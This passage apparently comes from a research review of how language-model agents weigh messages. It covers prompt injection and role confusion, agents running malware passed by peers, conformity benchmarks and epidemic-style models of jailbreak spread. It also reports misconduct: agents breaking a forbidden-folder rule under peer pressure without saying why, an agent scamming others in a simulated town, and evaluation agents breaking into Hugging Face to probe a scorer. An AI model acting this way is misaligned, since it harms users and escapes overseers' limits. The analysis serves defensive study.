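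The argument assumes that the surrounding text affects whether an agent obeys only by changing the perceived role, but it could have other effects. For example, a command formatted as program output may look like a quotation that nobody is meant to act on, and strange formatting may itself arouse suspicion. Counting some of these effects as part of the perceived role would make the claim broader and harder to test.

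A more direct test would change the perceived role inside the model without changing the text. Ye reports that his team's early attempts at this looked promising but weren't robust. He says the directions the probes find are "downstream measurements", not the cause.

Yu and colleagues had more success with Qwen-2.5-7B. They found the direction in its activations that separates instructions from data, then shifted the activations along it toward the data side. In a controlled test, this cut the attack success rate from 46% to 26% without reducing accuracy on harmless tasks.

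This is better evidence of a cause, but the push was very strong, at 32 times the amount by which an activation exceeded the average for harmless prompts. The direction may also carry more than role. In another experiment, the researchers took two genuine user requests, one needing a weather tool and the other a calculator, and copied only the component along this direction from one to the other. Doing this in the later layers switched the model's choice of tool in 82 to 98% of cases. If the direction carried only role, the copying should have had little effect, since both requests were instructions.

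Role confusion also doesn't explain why some models are safer than others. When users' messages appeared inside tool tags, they registered as user text almost as strongly in gpt-oss-120b (85%) as in gpt-oss-20b (88%). Yet ordinary planted commands succeeded 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% against the other models tested. The larger model may have recognised the attack, as Ye and colleagues would expect, or it may have been less likely to follow a planted command even after mistaking it for the user's.

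### Newer models and newer training

The probes need access to a model's activations, so Ye and colleagues could use them only on open-weight models. The models they used had about 20 to 120 billion parameters. All 1,000 agent trials used gpt-oss-20b, the most easily hijacked model in their tests.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, used an adapted role probe to measure how much planted text registered as system text rather than user text in two newer open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. In Qwen, the probe separated successful attacks from harmless prompts with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.82, but separated failed attacks from harmless prompts with an AUC of only 0.63. In Gemma, the difference was much smaller, with AUCs of 0.80 and 0.76. The link between role confusion and attack success therefore also appears in models other than gpt-oss-20b.

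However, another measure picked out successful attacks better, with areas of 0.95 and 0.89. It tracks how far a model's attention shifts from the user's instruction just before the model responds. Role confusion might cause this shift, but a command could also draw attention in other ways.

Gupta and Tembey also describe an experiment on Qwen3-8B. In 47% of 634 turns in which a probe had detected a planted instruction, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action. That doesn't always mean it carried out the attacker's command, but better recognition of risks wouldn't by itself fix this failure to act.

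In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini directly on conflicts between roles, using attacks that a program kept rewriting during training. The model's average robustness across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Some of these benchmarks differed from the training tasks or used attacks written by people, so the model didn't only memorise the attacks it had seen. But it could have learned to recognise a wider range of attacks without getting better at perceiving roles.

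The results for GPT-6 Astra in the previous section are also consistent with the model recognising attacks, since it improved far more on OpenAI's own attacks than on Gray Swan's. It would be more informative to repeat the crow test on Astra or Claude Opus 5 with the question inside real tool output, because that test contains no attack to recognise and doesn't require access to activations.

In the same forum replies, charlescye suspects that heavy training against attacks makes models give less weight to roles in general, including to their own reasoning. He has only anecdotal evidence for this. If he is right, the newer models resist attacks partly because they give the user less authority, and an attack success rate would not measure that change.

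## Do agents believe and obey other agents too readily?

Agents often run harmful commands that another agent passes to them, and they often give up correct answers when several other agents agree on a wrong one. But the experiments don't show that agents trust each other more than they trust users or documents. Deferring to other agents can also be right, because agreement among several informed sources is usually good evidence.

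A *peer agent* is another language-model agent working in the same system. Suppose the valve buyer now uses two agents, one that reads suppliers' pages and one that places orders and sends e-mail. The reading agent reports that the valves withstand 10 bar, then asks the ordering agent to e-mail the price list to an outside address. The ordering agent, which hasn't seen the page, should probably believe the figure because its peer has. But it should not send the price list, because the buyer never authorised this and the reading agent may only be repeating the command planted on the page.

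The instruction hierarchy gives little guidance on messages from other agents. None of the five roles in OpenAI's Model Spec is for peer agents, so a developer has to assign a peer's message some other role. If it is sent as a user message, it carries the user's authority.

### One command, three routes

In 2025, security researchers tested whether agents with access to a Linux terminal would install malware. The malicious command decoded and ran a hidden program that gave an outsider control of the computer. The command reached the agent in one of three ways: the user typed it, the agent looked up a document that contained it in invisible text, or a peer agent that had read such a document passed it on. The latest version of the work covers 18 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

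| Route | Models that ran it, earlier version | Models that ran it, latest version | Attempts that succeeded, latest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 7 of 17 (41%) | 17 of 18 (94%) | 74% |
| Poisoned document | 9 of 17 (53%) | 15 of 18 (83%) | 58% |
| Peer agent | 14 of 17 (82%) | 18 of 18 (100%) | 81% |

The earlier version seems to have tried one malicious prompt per route. The latest version tries six and counts a model as vulnerable if any of them works, which raises all three rates. The last column shows how many of the 108 attempts per route succeeded, counted from the detailed results. By that count, attacks through the peer route succeeded only 7 percentage points more often than attacks through the user route.

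The models obeyed the peer agent more often than the user overall only because of four models that mostly refused the user: Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4. These four ran the command in 6 of 24 attempts when the user typed it and in 18 of 24 when a peer sent it. The other 14 models obeyed the peer slightly less often than the user, in 70 of 84 attempts compared with 74 of 84.

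### Trust in peers, or a different prompt?

The wording of the message changed along with its sender, although the researchers argue that they kept everything else the same and that trust between agents is therefore the only possible explanation. When the user sent the command, it came inside a suspicious message. One version replaced letters with digits and demanded immediate execution without confirmation, and the other told the model to ignore everything it knew about a subject. In the researchers' example of one agent sending the command to another, the second agent receives only the command itself.

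This could explain the results for the four cautious models. They identified the command as malicious in all 18 cases where they refused the user, so they may have been recognising an attack, and the bare command had fewer signs of one.

The instructions changed too. The second agent's system prompt says that other agents invoke it "to complete specific operations", so an agent that runs a peer's command is doing what its developer told it to do. It should still refuse to install malware, since the prompt also asks it to work securely, but its obedience doesn't show that it trusts peers by default.

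An agent's rank may also affect how readily it defers to others. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* describes a study in which researchers cast language models as managers and employees or as principals and teachers. Agents in the junior role were more easily persuaded, and they complied more often with unsafe requests from a superior. An agent built to carry out other agents' requests is in a similar position to those in the junior role.

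One of the researchers' follow-up tests is evidence against the idea that agents generally trust their peers. They replaced the terminal with a tool that only checks whether a network address responds, and attached the malicious command to the address. The user and document routes still worked on all three models tested, but the peer route failed on all three because the model extracted the address and dropped the rest. The peer route worked on all three again when the tool was a file-search program that can itself run commands. The second agent's tools seem to have mattered as much as the source of the request.

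A fairer test would send the same bare command by all three routes, under a system prompt that doesn't mention who gives the orders. It would also include harmless commands the agent should run for its peers, so refusing everything doesn't count as success.

### Six peers who agree

Adopting a peer's answer differs from obeying its request, and some experiments have tested it with peers that are sometimes right. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built a benchmark called BenchForm from 3,299 difficult multiple-choice questions. A model first answers each question alone. It then sees the question again after six other agents have all given the same answer, which is correct in one condition and wrong in another.

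The next table shows how often models changed a wrong answer to the right one when their peers were right, and how often they abandoned a right answer when their peers were wrong. Treating the first rate as H and the second as F gives approximate values of d′ and c. They are approximate because the second rate includes changes to wrong answers that the peers didn't give.

| Model | Peers right | Peers wrong | d′ | c |
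|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 98.7% | 95.3% | 0.55 | −1.95 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.9% | 61.1% | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| Qwen2 72B | 56.1% | 28.9% | 0.71 | +0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.9% | 14.7% | 0.69 | +0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29.0% | 10.0% | 0.73 | +0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.0% | 9.2% | 0.15 | +1.25 |

The models differed enormously in how readily they went along with the group, but none was good at telling right groups from wrong ones. Llama 3.1 70B gave up the fewest correct answers, but mostly because it tended to keep its answers whatever its peers said; it was nearly as unlikely to switch when they were right.

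These models date from 2024 and earlier, and the newer evidence on conformity is thinner. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, placed agents in social networks and found that their opinions follow an S-shaped curve as peer pressure rises. The opinions hardly change under low pressure, shift sharply at a threshold that differs by model, and then level off. A test with a single group size can therefore make a model look immune to peer pressure or helpless against it, depending on which side of the threshold that size falls. According to an online summary of *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, an agent that decides after hearing from five peers becomes steadily less accurate as more of them are adversarial.

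Models can give in to pressure from peers that don't exist. *Frontier models cave to peer pressure*, a forum post about a paper from Waterloo, describes 22,500 trials in which models were told in the prompt that other named AI models had already agreed on a wrong answer. The models worked out the right answer in their private reasoning but submitted the wrong one. Two invented peers were enough to cause this. If the post describes the paper correctly, this is a clear case of models that can judge a message but don't act on their judgement.

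### Do agents remember who was right?

A group's record should affect how much its agreement counts. BenchForm tests whether it does by asking a few rounds of questions before a final one. In one version, the peers answer the earlier questions correctly and the final one wrongly. In the other, they do the reverse. Nobody tells the model which of the earlier answers were right. The table gives the share of questions a model had answered correctly by itself but got wrong in the group.

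| Model | Peers wrong, no earlier rounds | Peers wrong, after being right | Peers right, after being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |

Llama 3 70B was three times as likely to follow its peers into a mistake if they had been right before, which suggests that it took their record into account. Their record barely changed how often Qwen2 72B followed them, and Gemma 2 followed peers with a good record less often than peers with none.

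The last column is stranger, because these models had the right answer, heard six peers agree, and then chose something else. If a group is nearly always wrong, its support for an answer is evidence against that answer, so some movement away from it is defensible. But Llama 3 70B showed a loss of 62.3% after a single earlier round, and one wrong answer is weak evidence that a group is unreliable. The models might also have been continuing the series of wrong answers in the transcript, which would have nothing to do with trust. Attributing the earlier mistakes to a different group would separate this explanation from distrust of the peers.

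Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, designed a more direct test with two peers, one that had always been right and one that had always been wrong. They trained two small models, Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, to answer mathematics and coding questions after reading five earlier rounds and both peers' current answers. In some versions, the models were also given the peers' reasoning.

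At test time, the researchers reversed the peers' roles, so that the peer with the perfect record gave a wrong answer and the other gave the right one. A model that relied on the record would follow the wrong peer, and its accuracy would fall sharply. In a second test, both peers were wrong, which shows how well a model can keep to its own answer. The table gives the model's accuracy in each test, along with that of the same model trained without peers.

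| Model and task | Peers show | Alone | Better peer right | Roles reversed | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | Answers | 64.9% | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
| Qwen, mathematics | Reasoning too | 64.9% | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| Llama, mathematics | Answers | 37.8% | 43.2% | 51.4% | 13.5% |
| Llama, mathematics | Reasoning too | 37.8% | 86.5% | 83.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen, coding | Answers | 63.5% | 75.7% | 67.6% | 12.2% |
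| Qwen, coding | Reasoning too | 63.5% | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama, coding | Answers | 43.2% | 59.5% | 51.4% | 5.4% |
| Llama, coding | Reasoning too | 43.2% | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% |

Reversing the roles changed accuracy by at most 11 points and sometimes raised it, so the models were evidently choosing between the current answers on other grounds. In every row, the model was less accurate when both peers were wrong than when it worked alone. The drop was usually large, but it was only about 5 points for Llama in mathematics when it could read the peers' reasoning. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models make little use of the record and conform blindly.

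The first conclusion holds for these two models, though the percentages imply test sets of only about 37 mathematics and 74 coding questions, so 11 points is four mathematics questions. It is less clear why they ignored the record. The transcript has no answer key, so a model must solve the earlier problems itself to find out who was right, and a model with 3 billion parameters may not be able to. Larger models can work out which peers are reliable. On two sets of exam questions, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash picked out the most reliable of four peers 85 to 100% of the time when asked to, where guessing would give 25%. They also relied on the record once a separate step had made them assess it. It is unclear whether they would do so unprompted, since GPT-5.4 identified the better source every time in the swap test and still hardly used that source's record.

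The second conclusion is harder to accept as stated. During training, one of the two peers was always right, so choosing between their answers was a sound strategy. It failed only because the researchers changed that condition at test time. The result is a good warning about what such training teaches, but it is much weaker evidence of how agents behave without it.

### When the majority deserves to be followed

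An agent that always kept its own answer would ignore good evidence. The earlier formula for a single source extends to several. On a question with four options, suppose a peer is right 60% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. When that peer names an option, the odds on it are multiplied by 3 × 0.6/0.4, or 4.5. If n such peers independently name the same option, the odds are multiplied by 4.5ⁿ.

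Suppose an agent gives option B a probability of 10%, and every peer names B.

| Independent peers | Odds on B multiply by | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 20 | 69% |
| 3 | 91 | 91% |
| 6 | 8,300 | 99.9% |

An agent with this much doubt should change its mind after hearing from two such peers, so a threshold of two can be reasonable. But if the agent has worked out and checked its own answer, and gives B only a 0.1% chance, two such peers raise that to just 2%. The agent should then keep its answer. The models in the Waterloo trials therefore seem to have made a real mistake, while many of the concessions in BenchForm may have been reasonable guesses by a model that was unsure.

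How much the agreement of six agents should count depends on whether they reached their answers independently. Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and agents that have read the same web page may all be repeating one false sentence. In the extreme case, their agreement is no stronger evidence than a single agent's answer, and the probability of B should rise only to 33%. In BenchForm, the six peers are scripted and always unanimous, and the model cannot find out whether they reached their answers separately. Real agents could often find out by asking their peers what they looked at.

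### Argument and example

In 2026, the security company Check Point tested a different kind of influence, peer pressure. The test followed the Hugging Face incident, in which agents under test had coordinated through a shared message board. *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, by Check Point research engineer Laurmaa, describes an agent on a finance team that has to write a report using a file from a folder its instructions forbid it to open. To obey, the agent must say that it is blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it reads a board with updates from ten scripted teammates. The researchers recorded how often the agent opened the folder.

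They ran two series with different baselines, so each result is comparable only with the baseline of its own series.

| What the teammates did | Agent opened the folder |
|---|---|
| First series: no pressure | 33% |
| Insisted that the restriction had been lifted | 11% |
| Argued that the benefits outweighed the costs | 9% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 17% |
| One teammate accepted the rule, then broke it | 48% |
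| Second series: no teammate changed course | 44% |
| Four accepted the rule, then broke it | 74% |
| Eight accepted the rule, then broke it | 98% |

Arguing with the agent made it more obedient to the rule. When a teammate said the agent was choosing the worse option, the agent replied that the rule was "categorical". Teammates who announced that they had reconsidered and opened the folder, without giving a reason or asking for anything, made the agent far more likely to open it too.

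In more than 400 violations after a teammate had changed course, the agent never gave a teammate's behaviour as a reason, and about 90% of the time it gave no explanation at all. An investigator who read only the agent's own log would miss the teammate's influence.

A security vendor ran this experiment and uses it to promote a product that monitors agents. The experiment tested one model, which Laurmaa doesn't name, in one scripted scenario that the researchers tuned so that the agent started out undecided. The difference between 33% and 48% is unlikely to be chance. Laurmaa says each condition ran hundreds of times, and with 200 runs per condition, the difference would be about three standard errors.

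The contrast between argument and example is a less certain explanation. The teammates who insisted that the restriction had been lifted also claimed that several of them had already read the file, so the agent had examples in that condition too, and it still became more careful. The successful condition may have worked because the teammates first accepted the rule and then broke it. Laurmaa suggests that a reversal after initial agreement looks like a sign of new information, whereas someone who urges a violation from the start is easy to recognise as applying pressure. Testing this would require teammates who break the rule without first accepting it.

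Zhou and colleagues' results suggest another reason why an argument can sway a model less than a report of what somebody did. When both peers were wrong, Qwen kept 48.7% accuracy in mathematics if it could read their reasoning, but only 5.4% if it saw just their answers. A model can find flaws in reasoning it reads, but a bare answer or a report of what somebody did contains no reasoning to check. The comparison is loose because one experiment concerns mathematics and the other a rule. The impossible statistics discussed earlier also show that models don't always check what they read.

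Among people, an example often deserves more weight than advice because setting it can be risky. A colleague who opens a forbidden folder could be punished, so the act suggests that they believe it is allowed. On a message board, writing "I opened the folder" takes no more risk or effort than writing "you should open the folder", and an attacker who can post there can write it eight times. Later reversals should also count for less than the first, since those teammates may only be copying, but the agent gave them more weight. The first four reversals raised its log-odds of opening the folder by 1.3, and the next four raised them by about 2.8.

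The teammates' reversals may still have been some evidence that the restriction had been lifted. When the agent did explain itself, it cited an unverified message to that effect, and such a message is more believable when teammates suddenly start using the folder. But the teammates had no power to lift the restriction, however many of them there were. Their behaviour was a good reason to ask whoever had set the rule whether it still applied, and the agent was already under instructions to ask for help when it was blocked.

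## How do false claims and jailbreaks spread between agents?

False claims and jailbreaks spread when agents pick them up and pass them on faster than they drop them. In 2024, researchers used one altered image to spread a jailbreak through almost an entire simulated population of agents, but the agents stored every image they received, so the result provides little evidence about how agents decide what to trust. In a 2026 experiment with newer models, agents kept treating a false notice as true for days after one of them refuted it.

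Suppose the valve buyer has a team of agents. The reading agent copies the supplier's false safety certificate into the team's notes, the ordering agent repeats it in a purchase request, and another agent uses that request to write a safety file. The false claim spreads this far only if each agent accepts it, keeps it until its next message, and passes it on in a form the next agent also accepts.

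A false claim probably survives these steps more easily than a planted command, because agents routinely summarise facts for each other, and a summary can easily leave out a command. In one of the malware tests in the previous section, the attack failed because the receiving agent kept only a network address and dropped the command attached to it.

### A model of infection and recovery

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, describe this process with the kind of model that epidemiologists use for diseases. In each round, agents form random pairs in which one asks a question and the other answers. If the questioner carries the harmful content and the answerer doesn't, the answerer picks it up with probability β. Each carrier also loses the content with probability γ per round. If c is the share of agents that carry it, then:

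dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

A pair has a carrier asking and a non-carrier answering with probability c(1 − c), which is divided by 2 because there is one pair for every two agents. When carriers are rare, their number grows at a rate of about β/2 − γ, so the content spreads only if β is greater than 2γ. If it does, the share of carriers approaches 1 − 2γ/β; otherwise, the share falls to zero.

Gu and colleagues treat β as a single number. For a spoken or written claim, it helps to split β into the chance that a carrier mentions the claim and the chance that the listener accepts it. Suppose carriers mention a claim in 75% of the chats in which they ask the question, and γ is 0.1, so an agent keeps the claim for ten rounds on average. The claim then spreads only if listeners accept it more than 27% of the time. The table compares acceptance rates above and below this threshold when 1% of agents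 hold the claim at the start.

| Rounds | Listeners accept 80% (β = 0.6) | Listeners accept 20% (β = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 6.7% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 30% | 0.6% |
| 40 | 65% | 0.4% |
| Long run | 67% | 0% |

The same equation applies to true claims, such as the correction to the valves' pressure rating. The next table uses the three invented agents from the section on measurement and treats their concession rates as acceptance rates. It shows what share of a population of such agents would hold each claim in the long run.

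| Population | Accepts true claim | Accepts false claim | Holds true claim | Holds false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 90% | 80% | 70% | 67% |
| Resistant | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Selective | 50% | 5% | 47% | 0% |

The compliant and resistant agents have the same d′. A population of resistant agents stops the false certificate, but the correction dies out too. Only the selective agents, which have a higher d′, stop the false certificate and keep the correction. The calculation treats the two claims separately, but an agent that accepts the correction would often drop the false claim, which would raise γ for the false claim.

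In the model, an agent's chance of accepting a claim also doesn't depend on how many peers have already repeated it, but the experiments on conformity suggest that it does. If acceptance jumps once enough peers agree, as Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found for opinions, the same claim could die out with a few carriers but spread with many.

### Demonstrations from 2024

To test their model, Gu and colleagues simulated 256 agents running on LLaVA-1.5, an open language model that reads text and images. Each agent had an album of its ten most recent images. When one agent questioned another, it picked an image from its album and sent it with the question, and the answerer's software added the image to the answerer's album. The researchers altered one image so that agents would tend to pick it and then produce a particular harmful sentence, and they put it into a single agent's album.

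After 16 rounds, 81 to 87% of the agents were producing the sentence, depending on the type of alteration, and after 24 rounds about 98% were. When the researchers cut the albums from ten images to two, the share after 16 rounds fell from 78–90% to 44–56%. Images drop out of a smaller album sooner, which corresponds to a higher γ.

This experiment is weak evidence that agents trust each other too much, because the software stored every image automatically instead of letting agents decide whether to keep it. β was therefore close to 1 regardless of how the model judged the sender. When the researchers instead used a text message meant to persuade agents to spread harmful content, it infected none of them.

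In some failed attacks, which altered the image less, it kept spreading from album to album, but the agents stopped producing the exact sentence. An agent can therefore carry and pass on harmful content while its own behaviour looks normal.

The paper is best known for its simulation of a million agents. Its abstract says that one infected agent is enough, but according to the methods, this run began with the image in 1,024 agents' albums. The image reached almost all the agents within 32 rounds, which also fits 1,024 initial carriers better than one. Only a carrier that asks a question can infect another agent, so even with perfect transmission, the number of carriers grows by at most half per round on average. A single carrier would need about 38 rounds to reach 90% of a million agents, and 1,024 carriers would need about 21. A larger population still offers little protection, since going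 from a million agents to a billion would add only about 17 rounds. The paper gives 14 because its formula treats time as continuous.

Gu and colleagues also tested a population in which half the agents ran on LLaVA and half on another model, InstructBLIP. The image spread to almost all agents of both kinds. But the researchers had prepared it for both models, so the test doesn't show that an attack can spread to a model it wasn't prepared for.

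According to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), Lee and Tiwari (2024) showed in *Prompt Infection* that a compromised agent copies a malicious prompt and sends it to connected agents. Cohen and colleagues (2024) demonstrated Morris II, a self-copying message that spreads between e-mail assistants.

Ju and colleagues (2024) studied false knowledge instead of commands. According to the survey, they made some agents more persuasive and altered what those agents "knew". These agents produced evidence for the false claims, and the claims eventually spread to the whole community. An agent altered this way isn't lying, so a listener wouldn't find a motive to deceive. The listener would have to check the evidence, which models often fail to do when it looks rigorous.

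### Eight simulated towns

In 2026, the start-up Emergence AI tested how newer models react to false and malicious messages over several weeks. Its experiment, Emergence World 2, had eight simulated towns of ten agents each, according to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026). The towns started out identical, each with a bank, a notice board and more than 120 tools for tasks such as talking, voting, running code and transferring money. Seven towns each ran on a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the eighth used several.

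Most of the towns ran for 16 days. Inc. Russia reports that the agents in the Grok town ran out of energy and shut down on the fourth day, so only seven towns faced the researchers' attacks.

The attacks began with phishing messages that linked to a page promising free money and supplying code for the agents to run. Later messages contained the instructions themselves. Agents in all seven towns recognised the threat and warned their neighbours, but some agents still opened the link, ran the code or saved it. In the Mistral town, three agents saved the attacker's code in their long-term notes as valuable technical documentation.

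Emergence AI's researchers concluded that the agents' reasoning was disconnected from their actions, which would support the hypothesis that models can judge a message without acting on that judgement. *SEAM* (2026) found a similar gap in single agents that operate a computer. These agents often recognised a harm on the screen, but this didn't reliably stop them from causing it.

However, some of the worst behaviour in the Gemini town doesn't look like credulity. One agent successfully used the page's code to raise its own bank balance. Another identified the attack within minutes and warned the town, but later copied the attacker's style to trick other residents out of money. Better judgement of messages would not have stopped this second agent, because it already understood the scam and was willing to use it.

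A town's warning also doesn't show that every resident read and believed it. To measure the gap between judgement and action, the researchers would need to count how often the same agent called a message malicious and then followed it.

### A refutation that didn't spread

The attack on the tenth day was a forged notice from the town hall, claiming that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down leading AI systems, including the town and its residents. No town checked the claim before acting on it, although the agents had access to daily news. Within 78 minutes, the Gemini town passed a constitutional amendment in response. It later passed five more and voted to dissolve its bank.

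The DeepSeek town found out the truth fastest. After 2 hours and 45 minutes, one of its agents published a refutation saying that no such law existed. Yet over the next five days, agents in that town still treated the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries, according to Qubit. The agent that had published the refutation accounted for 56 of them, about the average for the town's ten agents.

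In the infection model, carriers recover when a refutation makes them drop the claim. Here the refutation had little effect, even on its author. One possible reason is that it was a single message, while the agents' notes, plans and conversations all mentioned the shutdown. The Claude town took two days to refute the notice publicly, and by then its agents had formed other beliefs around the supposed threat.

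The agents had some excuse for believing the notice, because it appeared to come from the town's own administration. They had less excuse for not checking it, since looking at the news took little effort compared with rewriting a constitution. In one version of the tests in *SEAM*, the decisive fact was in an extra e-mail that agents didn't need to open for their task. They opened it in at most 6% of runs, but in 8 of the 9 runs where they did, they didn't take the harmful action.

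In *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, Barkley (2026) reports a scenario in which agents accepted false information from their peers without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent.

The experiment can't show which model is best at telling true notices from false ones. The ten agents in a town influence each other, so each town is only one observation, and a second run with the same model might have gone differently. The accounts also don't mention testing a true notice for comparison, so a town that ignored every notice would have passed. Emergence AI argues that protection should come from the systems around agents rather than the agents' own judgement, and Qubit notes that the company sells services based on that idea.

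### How memory and shared pages keep a claim alive

None of the towns removed the traces of the phishing attack. About 46 hours after it ended, an agent in the Gemini town tried to open the malicious link again. Qubit says that the agent found the link in an old message and that the page was already offline, while the science news site Techno-Science says the agents had remembered the address. Either way, a check immediately after the attack would have missed this later attempt.

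Storing a message can also remove the reasons for distrusting it. A web page enters an agent's context tagged as tool output, but the agent's own note about the page may later be treated as the agent's knowledge. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark, AuthMemBench, that stores the same statement from sources with different authority. Memory systems that condense what they store can keep the statement but lose the record of whether it was a fact about the user, a source's observation or a standing instruction.

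An agent that later reads such a note can't judge whether the source is trustworthy, because the note no longer names it. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) adds that a harmful item may look like an ordinary preference or task note when an agent stores it. The item does damage only when an agent retrieves it or another agent reuses it.

If agents accept a self-copying command 0.5% of the time, in line with the low rates in most injection tests of the newest agents, and carriers again repeat it in 75% of the chats in which they ask the question, then β in the infection model is 0.00375. At that value, the command dies out unless agents keep it for more than about 530 rounds on average.

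If agents never delete anything, γ is zero and there is no threshold, so the command eventually reaches every agent at any acceptance rate above zero. It would still need about 2,450 rounds to spread from 1% of the agents to half, which leaves plenty of time for someone to notice it. False claims should spread faster, because models accept them far more often than they obey planted commands.

Agents can also pick up a false claim from shared articles, without talking to an agent that spreads it. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) simulates agents that have private memories and share a small web of articles, which they can search and add to. Fabricators plant false claims in messages and articles. Honest agents may believe a claim, remember it and publish their own articles repeating it, which other agents then find and treat as further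 evidence. This can sustain the belief after the fabricators have left. The new articles only repeat the claim, so they shouldn't make it more credible, but the models that Schuster and colleagues tested were strongly influenced by repeated text.

In the earlier example, the claim died out when listeners accepted it 20% of the time. Now suppose the agents also read a shared page, and each agent that doesn't hold the claim has a 1% chance per round of picking it up there. This adds 0.01(1 − c) to the equation. The share of agents that hold the claim now settles at 20% instead of falling to zero, because at that level as many agents pick it up each round as drop it. Making the agents more careful with each other's messages would lower this share, but only removing or correcting the page would bring it to zero.

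### Messages between OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. Nobody planted these messages. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

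Some of the 58% of agents that joined the attack may have done so without being persuaded by peers' messages. According to METR, the main motive for the attack seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, and agents facing the same evaluation could have had that motive without hearing from anyone else. The 500 or so agents that didn't join may have refused, or they may never have read the relevant messages. Comparing agents that had just read a call to join with similar agents that hadn't would give a better estimate of the messages' influence.

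Baronchelli (2026) points out in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* that the agents also developed shorthand and rules for coordinating their work. He sees a parallel in the simulated towns, where one agent introduced an expression and others soon used it without explanation. In one town, agents called independent reviewers "cold hands". Expressions like these are neither true nor false, and adopting them helps agents understand each other, so rapid spread through a group is not in itself a sign of gullibility.

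An agent should not act on every message it correctly believes. For example, a peer might post an accurate account of how to break into a computer system. Even a perfect ability to tell true messages from false ones would not make the agent safer here, and might make it a more effective attacker.

### What laboratory tests leave out

Real agents work in teams and read files from particular colleagues rather than meeting in random pairs, so a claim may spread quickly within one group and never leave it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes closer to this by simulating personal assistants that are connected only through the files their users share. Each of its large simulations has 30 people, who belong to overlapping circles such as a book club or a group of former coworkers.

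The researchers fixed who shared files with whom so that 65 to 80% of the assistants were within three steps of an initial carrier. They wanted outbreaks neither to die out nor to trivially reach every assistant. This setup is useful for comparing attacks or defences, but the number of infected assistants can't be used to estimate how far an attack would spread in a real office.

Many simulations also use the same model for every agent, which favours an attack made for that model. In the competition described earlier, none of the attacks that had worked on a weaker model worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A population of different models could therefore slow a jailbreak. Mixing models would probably do less to slow an ordinary false claim, since most models would accept that the valves have a certificate if nothing in their context or knowledge contradicts it.

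Filters and human checks are often missing too. In the example where listeners accept 80% of claims, a filter that removed two thirds of the messages carrying the claim would lower β to 0.2, the threshold, and the claim would slowly die out. But a filter that looks for planted commands would miss a false certificate, because it contains none. A person reviewing the safety file could catch the false certificate by asking the supplier for the document, but would probably miss it if several agents' reports agreed and the reviewer mistook them for separate sources.

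In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Sap and colleagues tested agents in a live setting. They gave the agents e-mail accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run commands, and let twenty AI researchers interact with them for two weeks. Among other problems, they saw unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. In a summary of the project, Shapira (2026) counts six agents, ten vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behaviour. The study shows that unsafe practices can spread outside a simulation, but six agents are too few to estimate β or γ.

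## Can agents be made more discerning, and not merely more suspicious?

A general warning to be careful mostly makes an agent accept less from everyone, right or wrong. Agents become more discerning when a prompt tells them which evidence to weigh, or when they learn from good and bad messages together. The gains so far are uneven, and some depend on knowing in advance what kind of bad message to expect.

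A remedy for agents that believe too easily should make them accept fewer bad messages without reducing their acceptance of good ones as much. In the terms used earlier, it should raise d′ (discrimination), not just c (reluctance to concede).

### Warnings and rules about evidence

Basta and colleagues added instructions to the system prompts of three models and replayed the same conversations. One version was a short warning not to simply agree with the user. The other, a longer evidence rule, required the model to re-check its answer when a user insisted or claimed expertise, and to change the answer only if the re-check or a specific argument supported the change. If a user disagreed without giving a reason, the model was to ask for one.

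The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B, which conceded to almost everyone without these instructions.

| Pressure | Instruction | User wrong | User right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed authority | None | 97.3% | 98.6% | – | – |
| Claimed authority | Warning | 78.7% | 96.5% | 0.98 | −1.28 |
| Claimed authority | Evidence rule | 10.7% | 38.0% | 0.93 | +0.77 |
| Plain disagreement | None | 98.8% | 99.1% | – | – |
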